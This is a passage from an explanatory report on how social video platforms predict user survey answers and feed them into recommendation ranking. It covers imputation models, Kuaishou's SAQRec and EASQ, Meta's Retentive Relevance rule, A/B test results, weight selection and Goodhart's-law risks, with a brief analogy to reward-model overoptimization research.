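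Meta also uses the predictions earlier, when the system gathers candidate videos. They help reorder the list of interests the system has inferred for each user, and Meta trains some of the models that fetch videos to reproduce the predictions. This matters because a good predicted answer cannot help a video that never becomes a candidate.

### Filling in the missing answers

Another approach is to estimate the answers people would have given about what they have already watched, and to train the recommender on these estimates as if they were real answers. Statisticians call this imputation. YouTube does this because it wants to count valued watchtime but only a few viewers give star ratings. Cunningham and colleagues quote Cristos Goodrow, who wrote in 2021 that YouTube had trained a model to "predict potential survey responses for everyone". They also cite a 2019 paper that describes the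 method, a neural network whose predicted answers feed into YouTube's ranking. YouTube's *Recommendations*, an explainer for the public, lists satisfaction surveys among the signals the system uses.

The Google recommender that Christakopoulou and colleagues describe uses imputed answers to choose candidates. It works by reinforcement learning, in which software learns what to recommend from a numerical reward that follows each recommendation. Normally the reward is engagement, such as time spent. Here the researchers multiplied it by the estimated probability that the person was satisfied:

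reward = engagement × probability of satisfaction

If someone watches for 100 seconds and the estimated probability is 0.9, the reward is 90. If the probability is 0.6, the reward is 60, which proved too high. In live tests, this version reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The researchers got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever the probability was below 0.75.

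The part of the network that estimates satisfaction shares its lower layers with the part that chooses recommendations. Those layers learn about users and items from engagement data, which are thousands of times more plentiful than survey answers. Training the satisfaction part does not change the shared layers.

Zhang and colleagues train SAQRec, Kuaishou's imputation system, in two stages. They train a satisfaction model on the survey answers, weighted to account for the chance of collecting each one, and use it to estimate answers for all the other video views. They then train the main recommender to predict both clicks and these estimated answers. The recommender also receives each user's click history, sorted into nine groups by estimated satisfaction, so it can treat a video someone apparently enjoyed differently from one they only watched.

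After the second stage has run for a while, the recommender may predict satisfaction better than the model that supplied its labels, so Zhang and colleagues mixed the recommender's own estimates into the labels. Starting on the third pass through the data worked best. When they started later, the recommender had already fitted too closely to the first model's mistakes.

Their data came from one week in 2023 and covered 9,756 people who had answered at least one questionnaire, with about 6.5 million interactions and 62,000 answers. That is about one answer per 100 interactions, far more than Kuaishou gets from its users in general. In the main offline test, SAQRec had to rank the last video each person had clicked on against 99 random ones. It put that video first 36.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best alternative. The result shows that survey answers help predict clicks, but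 the test didn't measure satisfaction, and a system that learned to rank satisfying videos above merely clickable ones might even do worse on it.

### A separate set of parameters for answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes Kuaishou's later system, EASQ. Its designers argue that the feed is slow to reflect new answers when models like SAQRec learn from them offline and pass estimates to the recommender in a second step. EASQ learns from clicks and answers together as they arrive. Because thousands of clicks and watch times could outweigh each answer, part of the system is reserved for learning from answers alone.

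The main network turns facts about the user and the video into a list of numbers, and a small add-on produces a correction to this list. The add-on uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces one large table of parameters with two narrow ones. For example, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million parameters, while two tables of 1,000 by 8 have 16,000 in total. A few answers are much more likely to be enough to train the smaller number of parameters.

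The corrected list then goes to two branches, one that predicts behavior and one that predicts survey answers. Training on behavior cannot change the add-on, and training on answers cannot change the main network.

Three losses guide the training. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the system is, and training tries to make it smaller.

The *behavior loss* compares two videos. If the user's behavior suggests that they preferred video *i* to video *j*, the loss is

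−log(sigmoid(score of *i* − score of *j*))

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.31 if the system scores the preferred video one point higher, 0.69 if it scores both the same and 1.31 if it scores the preferred one a point lower.

The *satisfaction loss* uses the same formula for the other branch, but the survey answers decide which video should score higher.

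The *alignment loss* uses the answers to train the behavior branch, the only one that ranks videos in the live feed. The designers adapted it from direct preference optimization, a way of training language models on people's choices between two responses. It compares how much higher each branch scores a video that got a better answer than one that got a worse answer. Suppose the satisfaction branch scores them 0.8 and 0.4, a ratio of 2, while the behavior branch scores them 0.6 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.2. The loss then pushes the behavior branch to raise its ratio.

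The original technique compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, which stops training from straying too far. Kuaishou uses the satisfaction branch for the comparison instead because it stays up to date. A constant in the formula, set at 0.1, makes this comparison weak. In the example, the push would be only about 5% weaker if the behavior branch had already reached a ratio of 3. With scores like these, the alignment loss is close to a steady push toward whatever the answers favor.

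The total is

total loss = behavior loss + λ₁ × satisfaction loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the designers choose. Raising λ₂ improved the results up to a point, after which ranking got worse. In this design the answers influence the feed only through training, whereas Meta's predicted answer is a separate number that the platform can add to its final score with any weight it likes.

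Kuaishou also rebuilt competing methods and compared them offline using NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the videos people rated well appear near the top of the first five.

| System | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking model with answers added as labels | 0.335 | 0.347 |
| Google's imputation network | 0.348 | 0.355 |
| SAQRec | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| EASQ | 0.373 | 0.378 |

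EASQ's lead is plausible, but its designers built all four versions and presumably tuned EASQ most carefully. The test also uses only pairs of videos for which Kuaishou had answers, and EASQ's losses, unlike SAQRec's, do not weight answers to account for the chance of getting them. The system could therefore score well by fitting the tastes of the people who respond.

### Results in live tests

All four teams ran A/B tests against a version of their own system. The two EASQ figures are for the two settings.

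| System | Test | Change in actual survey answers | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's True Interest model | More than 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Google's imputation network | Over a month | Five stars +0.48%, one or two stars −1.89% | Likes +0.53%, dislikes −1.11% |
| SAQRec | Seven days, 10% of traffic | Not reported | Watch time +0.124% |
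| EASQ | Seven days, 5.1% of traffic | Satisfied +0.93% and +0.53%, dissatisfied −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |

These percentages are relative changes, so most are small in absolute terms. At Kuaishou, the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied answers rose by 1.6% and 1.7%. In the 2023 data that Zhang and colleagues used, 71.2% of the answers were favorable, and a 1.6% rise in the ratio would bring that share to 71.5%. Meta's effects are several times larger, perhaps because its system is better or because its previous one was easier to improve.

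For Google, the table gives the real survey ratings, but the researchers' main measure was a prediction. Survey answers were too rare to compare the two groups precisely, so a separate model estimated an answer for everything people had engaged with. By this measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The separate model used quite different features and a different architecture from the satisfaction model used in ranking, which reduces the risk that it repeated that model's errors. But both models learned from surveys on the same platform, so they could share any error that comes from who answers them. The fall in dislikes and the 3.03% fall in dismissed recommendations are better evidence, because neither signal was used to train the satisfaction model.

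Survey answers and engagement rose together in every test that measured both. People may engage more with videos they value, or the predicted answers may mostly contain information about engagement, so that adding them slightly improves the system's engagement model. Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure rose by only 0.04%, and a one-week test is too short to distinguish these explanations.

### How much the predictions miss

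One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Cunningham and colleagues add that better predictions are possible in some cases.

Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict, because people tap carelessly or would answer differently an hour later. But noise probably doesn't explain all of it. If the same people were asked twice and their answers correlated at 0.6, a perfect model's predictions would correlate with a single answer at √0.6, or about 0.77. For 0.2 to be the best possible result, the two rounds of answers would have to correlate at only 0.04.

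Weak predictions can still improve a feed, because ranking chooses among many posts. If users' answers follow a bell curve and a platform uses perfect predictions to pick the best of ten posts, the chosen post will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, it will be about 0.3 standard deviations better. That is a fifth of the possible gain, but it requires no effort from the user and applies to every slot in the feed.

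The correlation of 0.2 could describe the same model as the AUC of 0.77 that TikTok reported for its satisfaction survey, even though 0.2 sounds worse. A model with an AUC of 0.77 would have a correlation of about 0.2 if 5% of people gave the bad answer, and about 0.46 if half did. These conversions assume that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for good and bad answers. Platforms rarely publish how their answers split, so outsiders can't easily tell whose model is better.

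#### What engagement features cannot show

If two videos have the same features, the model must predict the same answer for both. Suppose people are equally likely to finish, like and share a repair tutorial and a staged street fight, but 70% say the tutorial was worth watching and 30% say so about the fight. A model that used only the predicted chances of finishing, liking and sharing would give both about 50%, losing the difference the survey was meant to measure.

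Christakopoulou and colleagues used more than two million rated interactions to measure how often this could happen. People who gave higher ratings had usually watched more of the item, but ratings still varied widely among interactions where people had watched the same proportion.

The researchers then tested which features best predicted the ratings. Knowing which item it was helped more than knowing how long the user spent on it, and the best predictions combined the item, its creator, the time spent and the user's history. The user's history alone predicted ratings as well as all the facts about the item together. Some people are evidently easier to please than others, or consistently receive better recommendations.

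Identifying the item helps only if the system has already learned something about it, and the system has little data on a video uploaded a minute ago. Meta's layer avoids some of this difficulty because its inputs include facts about the content, but it can still only be as good as the engagement predictions it builds on.

#### People whose answers differ from their behavior

Suppose ten people regularly watch betting clips to the end. Nine say they are satisfied, but the tenth, who is trying to stop gambling, says no. A model given only their viewing data will estimate a 90% chance of satisfaction for all ten. That estimate is right on average but badly wrong for the tenth person, the only one whose answer added something to the viewing data.

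The obvious remedy is to use each person's own earlier answers as a feature. Zhang and colleagues do this in SAQRec, which keeps separate lists of the videos a user said they were satisfied and dissatisfied with. In their test, removing the component that uses these lists to separate satisfying from unsatisfying clicks hurt the results more than removing any other part. But most people have never answered a survey, so most lists would be empty. Zhang and colleagues also found larger gains for people with medium or high activity than for light users, and Meta names people with sparse histories as a group it still needs to serve better. Light users are often also the least likely to answer surveys, which leaves the model with little activity and few answers to learn from.

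Several platforms told the workshop that the same model's accuracy also varied by user and by kind of content, such as cats and politics. A good average can hide weak results for some subjects or users. If 3% of a platform's 100,000 answers concern politics, the model has only 3,000 answers on that subject. Politics is also where the audit of Twitter found the widest gap between the ranked feed and what people said they wanted. The platforms suggested collecting extra answers where the model is weak. Differences between languages may be less of an obstacle. According to a 2019 Facebook document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, models that predicted whether people considered a comment high or low quality performed well in languages other than English.

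#### Language models as predictors

A language model can read a post before anyone has engaged with it, which might help with new posts and unusual subjects. Meta says it is exploring large language models to improve its survey predictions. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) addresses a related problem in search, predicting how satisfied people are with AI overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. It pairs behavior logs with people's satisfaction scores, using data from a purpose-built study and a commercial search engine. The model reasons step by step, and its training rewards good intermediate reasoning as well as the right final answer.

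Satisfaction is probably easier to judge in search than in a feed, because a search starts with a question that the overview either answers or doesn't, while someone scrolling through videos often has no stated purpose. A language model that knows nothing about the viewer can only estimate what a typical person would say, which might work for "Is this kind of post good for the world?" but not for "Does this video match your interests?" If the model reads the viewer's history, it again relies on behavior, though it might draw better inferences from that behavior than a small layer can. A platform could test both on answers from a random sample of users, with extra answers from light users and on political posts.

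## Adding predicted answers to the ranking score

A predicted survey answer affects the feed only if it changes the order of posts. The simplest way to use it is to multiply it by a weight and add it to the score, like a predicted click. For example, three invented posts have scores of 1.00, 0.96 and 0.93 before the survey prediction is added, and their predicted chances of a good answer are 20%, 50% and 80%. The table shows how the order changes with the weight on that prediction.

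| Weight on the predicted answer | Post A (20%) | Post B (50%) | Post C (80%) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.930 | A, B, C |
| 0.05 | 1.010 | 0.985 | 0.970 | A, B, C |
| 0.11 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.018 | A, C, B |
| 0.12 | 1.024 | 1.020 | 1.026 | C, A, B |
| 0.20 | 1.040 | 1.060 | 1.090 | C, B, A |

At a weight of 0.05, the survey does not change the order of these posts, while at 0.20 it reverses their order. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys in ranking even when they hardly affect what anyone sees.

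### How platforms choose weights

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) write in *Choosing the Right Weights* that employees usually set the weights by hand. The employees rely on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgment because testing every combination would be impractical. Even five weights with four possible settings each would make 1,024 versions of the feed.

Many platforms want to find the weights that bring the most people back in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to do this. Experiments must be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from its existing logs are more precise but are biased by differences between users. For example, people who share many posts may return more often because they are keen users, not because the feed showed them posts worth sharing.

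Survey answers can also help set the other weights. If people usually say the posts they share were worth their time, but often say the posts they comment on were not, the platform can raise the weight on shares. Facebook has run surveys to learn how different kinds of engagement relate to value.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the quantities in the ranking formula from the metrics a company uses to decide whether to launch a change, typically clicks, views and quality scores. A company may therefore include a predicted survey answer in the formula but set its weight based on engagement.

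### Value against noise

Milli, Pierson and Garg worked out mathematically what the weights should be. In their model, a feed ranks two items for one user, who would value one of them more on reflection. The feed predicts several behaviors for each item, such as clicks and likes, and puts the item with the higher weighted sum first. The best weights are the ones most likely to put the better item on top. They depend on two properties of each behavior:

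- *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely the user is to do it with the better item than with the worse one. Likes are more value-faithful than clicks, because people click on many things they turn out not to value.
- *Noise* is how much the prediction would vary if the platform had trained its model on a different sample of data. It is usually larger for rare behaviors.

The best weight for a behavior is proportional to

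value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the noise

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation.

A ranking score can include a predicted survey answer as one more signal. This prediction is probably more value-faithful than a predicted click but also noisier, because the platform has so few survey answers to learn from. Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both figures are 0.3 for survey answers. The best weight for each signal is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its noise, which gives 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10 for clicks and 0.3 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 3.3 for survey answers. Clicks should therefore get three times the weight of survey answers, even though survey answers are three times as value-faithful.

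| Share of weight on clicks | Share of weight on survey | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 76% |
| 0% | 100% | 76% |
| 25% | 75% (in proportion to value-faithfulness) | 78% |
| 75% | 25% (the best weights) | 84% |

If the platform halved the noise in its survey predictions, the survey's best share of the weight would rise from 25% to 57%, and the better item would come first 94% of the time. Halving the noise typically takes about four times as many answers. A low weight on surveys can therefore be right for a platform with few answers, but such a platform also has a reason to collect more.

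The model assumes that errors in different predictions are independent. This is doubtful for a survey model built on engagement predictions, as Meta's interest model is. If the system overestimates the chance that someone will finish a video, it will probably overestimate their survey answer too, so the survey adds less information than the example suggests.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula on data about roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They used the "love" reaction, not survey answers, as evidence of value, and measured the value-faithfulness of each of the six reactions by how closely it tracked "love". For 2017, they set the weights using one month's data and ranked the next month's popular links. Their weights put more valued links at the top than Facebook's weights, which counted each reaction other than a like as five likes. Their weights also did better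 than weights that ignored noise. The top links included less misinformation and came from better websites.

The result for value partly depends on the choice of "love" as the standard, and no one scrolled through the new rankings. The results for misinformation and website quality are more persuasive because fact-checkers' verdicts and expert ratings of websites were not used to set the weights.

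### When creators respond to the weights

Creators can also try to raise a signal without improving the item, for instance with a clickbait title. In the model, this is equally hard for both creators, so they put in the same effort and neither moves up in the ranking. The better item still ranks first as often as before, so the best weights for users do not depend on how easily creators can manipulate a signal. Creators are worse off because their effort gains them nothing, and the best weights for them favor signals that are hard to manipulate.

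This conclusion would change if one creator could manipulate the signal more easily than the other. If the maker of the worse item were better at clickbait, the two creators' efforts would no longer cancel out, and users would suffer too. The model also assumes that each item's value is fixed, but ranking weights can change what people make. According to a leaked Facebook document, European political parties felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them to post more negatively.

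### Meta's question about returning

Bakhshi and colleagues tested Meta's question about returning, which they call "Retentive Relevance", in live ranking. First they compared it with the "worth your time" and interest questions, asking each separately between December 2024 and January 2025.

The researchers trained a model to predict whether a person who answered would return the next day. They counted someone as returning only if that person watched more than a minimal number of videos, to exclude people who opened the app by accident. The baseline model used 28 days of past activity, activity on the same day, facts about the video, and the person's age group and time on the platform. The researchers then added the answers to one question at a time.

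| Information used | Survey answers | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history | AUC, people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | – | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

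Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than likes, shares or comments did.

The three questions partly overlap. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with the interest question. They were closer to "worth your time" for videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, and closer to the interest question for videos about celebrities or fashion. In an earlier preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues gave the 0.63 a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.75, which must be an error because it excludes the estimate. The peer-reviewed version gives 0.61 to 0.65.

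Unsurprisingly, a question about returning predicts returns best, because someone who opens the app every morning out of habit can say "very likely" after almost any video. The 28 days of history should account for much of this habit, but not all of it, especially for newer users. The comparison shows which question best predicts Meta's retention measure, but "worth your time" could still be the better guide to what people value on reflection. The comparison cannot show whether people return *because* of the videos they rated highly, since testing that requires changing the feed.

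### A rule with a boost and a demotion

Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate the chance, *p*, that a person would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. In the last stage of ranking, the system adjusts each video's score as follows:

- If *p* is above 0.76, it adds a fixed boost.
- If *p* is below 0.38, it subtracts a demotion factor × (0.38 − *p*).
- If *p* is between the two, the score stays the same.

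The paper does not give the size of the boost or the demotion factor. With a boost of 0.05 and a factor of 0.5, the three invented posts change places:

| Post | Base score | *p* | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) = −0.09 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.50 | None | 0.96 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.98 |

The middle zone keeps the feed stable where the model is unsure. Bakhshi and colleagues chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the model's confident positive predictions would be right. For the lower threshold, they aimed for 60% of the negative predictions to be right, so about two in five demoted videos would be ones the person would have rated well. Subtracting less from videos just below 0.38 reduces the effect of these mistakes.

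With these settings, the survey can raise a video's score by at most 0.05 or lower it by at most 0.19, so it can never reverse the order of two videos whose base scores differ by more than 0.24.

### The 14-day test

Meta then A/B tested the rule for 14 days. The table shows the changes compared with the control group, with 95% margins of error.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
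| Rate of skipping videos | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Rate of liking videos | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 ± 0.039 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" presses | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The units are unclear even in the peer-reviewed version, where the column heading indicates percentage changes but the caption gives percentage points. Percentage changes make more sense, because sessions per user is a count, which cannot rise by percentage points, and reported content could fall by 1.36 points only if people had been reporting far more than they probably do.

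On that reading, if 10 million people each opened the app five times a day, the new rule would add about 15,000 sessions to a daily total of 50 million. Given the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from 2,000 to 28,000. The results table includes only statistically significant changes, so if Meta tested many other measures, a result as close to zero as the one for sessions could be due to chance.

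Reports and negative feedback fell by much more than their margins of error, but the survey may not have caused the whole drop. The model's inputs include signs of negative feedback, so it may have learned to demote the kinds of videos that people tend to report. A third group, whose feed used the same inputs without the survey answers, would have shown how much the survey added.

### Two Facebook tests in 2020

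In 2020, Facebook ran a 15-day test that added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content. This cut views of misinformation by 12%, according to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a leaked launch announcement for "worth your time" ranking of political content, which may describe the same change. The test suggests that ranking by predicted answers to a question about people's own time can reduce views of misinformation, even though the question isn't about misinformation. However, two weeks is too short to tell whether the effect lasted.

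*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, describes another set of experiments, based on asking users whether a post was good or bad for the world. Facebook's surveys showed that people were more likely to call widely seen posts bad for the world. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then demoted those posts. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

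The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version. To illustrate the difference with a rule like Meta's later one, suppose the strict version subtracts 2 × (0.2 − *p*) from the scores of posts with a *p* below 0.2, and the mild version subtracts 0.5 × (0.4 − *p*) from the scores of those below 0.4. A post with a *p* of 0.35 loses nothing under the strict version and 0.025 under the mild one. A post with a *p* of 0.05 loses 0.30 under the strict version and 0.175 under the mild one, so the worst posts lose less under the mild version.

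A Facebook spokesman told the newspaper that the company never makes a change to its feed "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the reporters had no decision-making authority. But according to the quoted summary, the team tried a different approach because sessions fell. The team used the survey to choose which posts to demote and limited how far it demoted them based on the effect on sessions.

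Cunningham and colleagues also note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. They cite claims by former Facebook employees that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, users still gave their own opinions, but on a question Facebook had chosen to fit its existing measures.

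### Do survey signals bring people back?

There is little evidence linking survey prediction models to retention. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at least one of their models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. They said the result depended on how the survey question was worded and on whether retention was measured in views or sessions. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this relationship.

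Company papers have since reported small gains, such as Meta's 0.030 for sessions and the 0.04% rise in seven-day retention that Kuaishou found for EASQ. In both cases, the company's own staff designed the system, ran the test and chose which results to publish. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their data and systems are proprietary, so no outsider can repeat the analysis. The peer-reviewed version of their paper adds a caution missing from the preprint, that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". By contrast, the first "bad for the world" test reduced sessions. These results suggest that a mild survey term probably does not reduce visits to a platform, but they do not suggest that it increases them much.

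A short test can also get the direction of an effect wrong, as it did when Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking. Something similar happened when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but more than a holdout group after three months. Sessions might have recovered in the same way under the strict demotion that Facebook abandoned, or they might have kept falling.

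*Better Feeds* (2025), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes that platforms run long-term holdouts continuously and report the results. This would address the short length of company tests and the secrecy around them. However, an ordinary holdout group misses all of a platform's recent changes, so comparing it with other users doesn't isolate the effect of the survey term. To measure that effect, the platform would have to remove only the survey term for a random group and keep everything else up to date.

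The group would also have to be very large. If the standard deviation of sessions per user is about as large as the average, reliably detecting a change of 0.03% takes roughly 170 million people in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier activity could cut this to about 33 million, if that activity correlates at 0.9 with what they do later. Most outside researchers can recruit only a few thousand people, too few to detect such an effect, so an answer depends on what platforms are willing to measure and publish. The holdout could be much smaller if the effect grew over time. The study should also include a survey question about people's experience that the model was not trained on, because answers to the trained question would partly reflect how well the system had learned to produce them.

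## What goes wrong when survey answers become the target

Once predicted survey answers help to order a feed, the ranking promotes posts with high predictions, including some that aren't worth anyone's time. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control.

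A feed ranks posts using a model's predictions of people's survey answers. These predictions differ from the actual answers, and the answers differ from what people would endorse on reflection. Optimizing for the predictions can widen both gaps.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal diverge. The feed examples here are invented.

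- *Regressional:* choosing whatever scores highest also selects for noise. The post with the highest predicted answer is usually better than average, but it is usually also one that the model has overrated.
- *Extremal:* strong selection leads to cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Suppose someone rates gardening videos highly when one video in ten is about gardening. If the feed then shows little else, the thirtieth gardening video in a row may bore them.
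- *Causal:* the measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure does not change the goal. People tend to finish videos that satisfy them, so a model learns to treat finishing as a sign of satisfaction. If the platform switches to ten-second clips, more people finish and predicted satisfaction rises, although nobody is happier.
- *Adversarial:* someone with other aims manipulates the measure. A creator might end every video by asking viewers to tap the top answer if a survey appears.

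### How much of a high score is noise

If predictions correlate at 0.2 with actual answers and both follow bell curves, a post whose prediction is one standard deviation above the mean will have an answer only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. The table extends the earlier example of choosing the best of ten posts to larger pools, with all figures in standard deviations.

| Posts to choose from | Prediction for the chosen post | Average actual answer | Average actual answer if the model badly overrates one post in 1,000 |
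|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

In the third column, choosing from more posts always helps, even though the difference between the prediction and the answer grows from 1.23 to 2.59. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to correct, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction, which here is to multiply each prediction by 0.2. This leaves the order of posts unchanged if the model is equally accurate about all of them, but platforms report that accuracy varies by subject. If the correlation is 0.3 for pets and 0.1 for politics, a pet video and a political video that are both predicted to score two standard deviations above average should be corrected to 0.6 and 0.2.

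The last column assumes that one post in 1,000 gets a prediction five standard deviations above average for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as a mislabeled topic. The chance that at least one such post is present is 1% among ten posts and 63% among 1,000. If one is present, the ranking will almost certainly pick it, so choosing from 1,000 posts gives a worse result than choosing from ten.

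*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a more general version of this result. The effect is weak if errors follow a bell curve. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in real value, higher scores go with lower value among the top-scoring items. X gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts for each timeline, so feeds do choose from the very top of the scores. Only the platforms can tell whether their survey predictions contain enough large errors to cause this reversal.

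### Evidence from reward models

Some of the most careful experiments on over-optimizing a learned measure come from research on language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers train chatbots to score well on these predictions, much as a platform ranks posts by predicted survey answers.

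Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimized responses to score well on a smaller model and checked how the large one scored them.

One of their methods was to generate *n* responses and keep the one that the small model scored highest, which resembles a feed choosing among *n* candidates. The true score rose at first and then fell, following the formula

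true score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the chatbot's ordinary responses. It equals the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for example, the true score is 0.83 for the best of 10 responses, 1.00 for the best of 150, 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully at up to 60,000.

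"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in true reward mainly to the extremal effect, since normally distributed noise alone would slow the rise but never reverse it. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The threshold would differ for a survey model, but a platform with few answers on a subject should expect similar problems.

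A platform can keep collecting new answers as its ranking changes. Gao and colleagues' formulas imply that retraining on fresh judgments reduces the extremal part of the problem but leaves the regressional part, though they did not test this. In a feed, surveys can correct the model when it overrates a post, because people see the post, but mistakes tend to last when it underrates one, because few people do.

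These experiments are strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but only indirect evidence about feeds. They used software in place of people, and the chatbot wrote its own responses, whereas a feed chooses among existing posts. Gao and colleagues also treated the large model's judgments as correct by definition, so their results cover how predictions differ from answers, but not how answers differ from what people would endorse.

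### Creators and users adapt

Creators can produce extreme posts that would not otherwise exist for a feed to choose. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Each survey question has its own easy imitation of quality. A question about returning to see more posts like this one rewards a cliffhanger, and a question about inspiration rewards a stock moral at the end.

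Surveys give some protection against gaming, because creators don't know who will be surveyed and usually can't see the answers. They can still see which of their videos reach more people and copy those. In the model by Milli, Pierson and Garg, the efforts of equally skilled creators cancel out, but some publishers have whole teams for this work.

Users can adapt too, once they realize that their answers steer the feed. Someone who enjoyed ten gossip clips may say they were dissatisfied so that the feed shows fewer of them. That answer is a less accurate record of what they enjoyed, but perhaps a more accurate one of what they want on reflection. Exaggeration is more harmful, because if a 5 changes the feed more than a 4, people who would honestly choose 4 have a reason to choose 5. If they do, the platform can no longer tell good videos from excellent ones.

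Organized groups can misuse report buttons, but surveys are harder for them to manipulate because they can't decide when a card will appear. Kuaishou shows one card per 200 views, so 500 people who each watch a rival's video once would get only two or three cards. But ordinary viewers answer fewer than 2% of their cards, so 100,000 ordinary views would produce at most about ten answers. If the group's members always answered, they could supply a fifth of the total while making up 0.5% of the audience. Weighting answers by response propensity would reduce the group's influence if the platform had noticed that these accounts answer unusually often.

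### The company chooses the question

A company can distort a survey before anyone answers it by choosing a question whose results suit the company, as Facebook reportedly did with "good for the world". Cunningham and colleagues report that multiple platforms had experimented with survey wording to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality measures. This is reasonable, because answers that match no other measure may be meaningless. But once a company has chosen a question because its answers agree with a measure, those answers are no longer independent evidence that the measure is right.

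Trying many questions also produces correlations by chance. If a company tests 20 wordings that have no real connection to the outcome it cares about, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The main concern with Meta's "Retentive Relevance" question is that Bakhshi and colleagues judged it by next-day returns. By that standard, a question that identified people who kept coming back to something they regretted would have looked weak. Luck is a smaller concern, because they compared only three questions and found a large difference.

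Some evidence suggests that the question measures something other than engagement. The answers improved predictions of return, and their mutual information with each engagement signal was low, below 0.15. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. However, a value just below 0.15 would still allow a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between two quantities that follow bell curves, depending on the unit used for mutual information.

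The model used in the ranking is less independent than the survey answers because it relies on predicted actions and other logged data, so it can capture only the part of the answers that such data predict. The question probably measures something that clicks and likes miss, but Bakhshi and colleagues have not shown that it measures anything beyond the intention to return, which is close to the retention that Meta already tracks. Meta could test this by comparing people who return equally often and checking whether their answers predict how they feel about their time on the app a week later.

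### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

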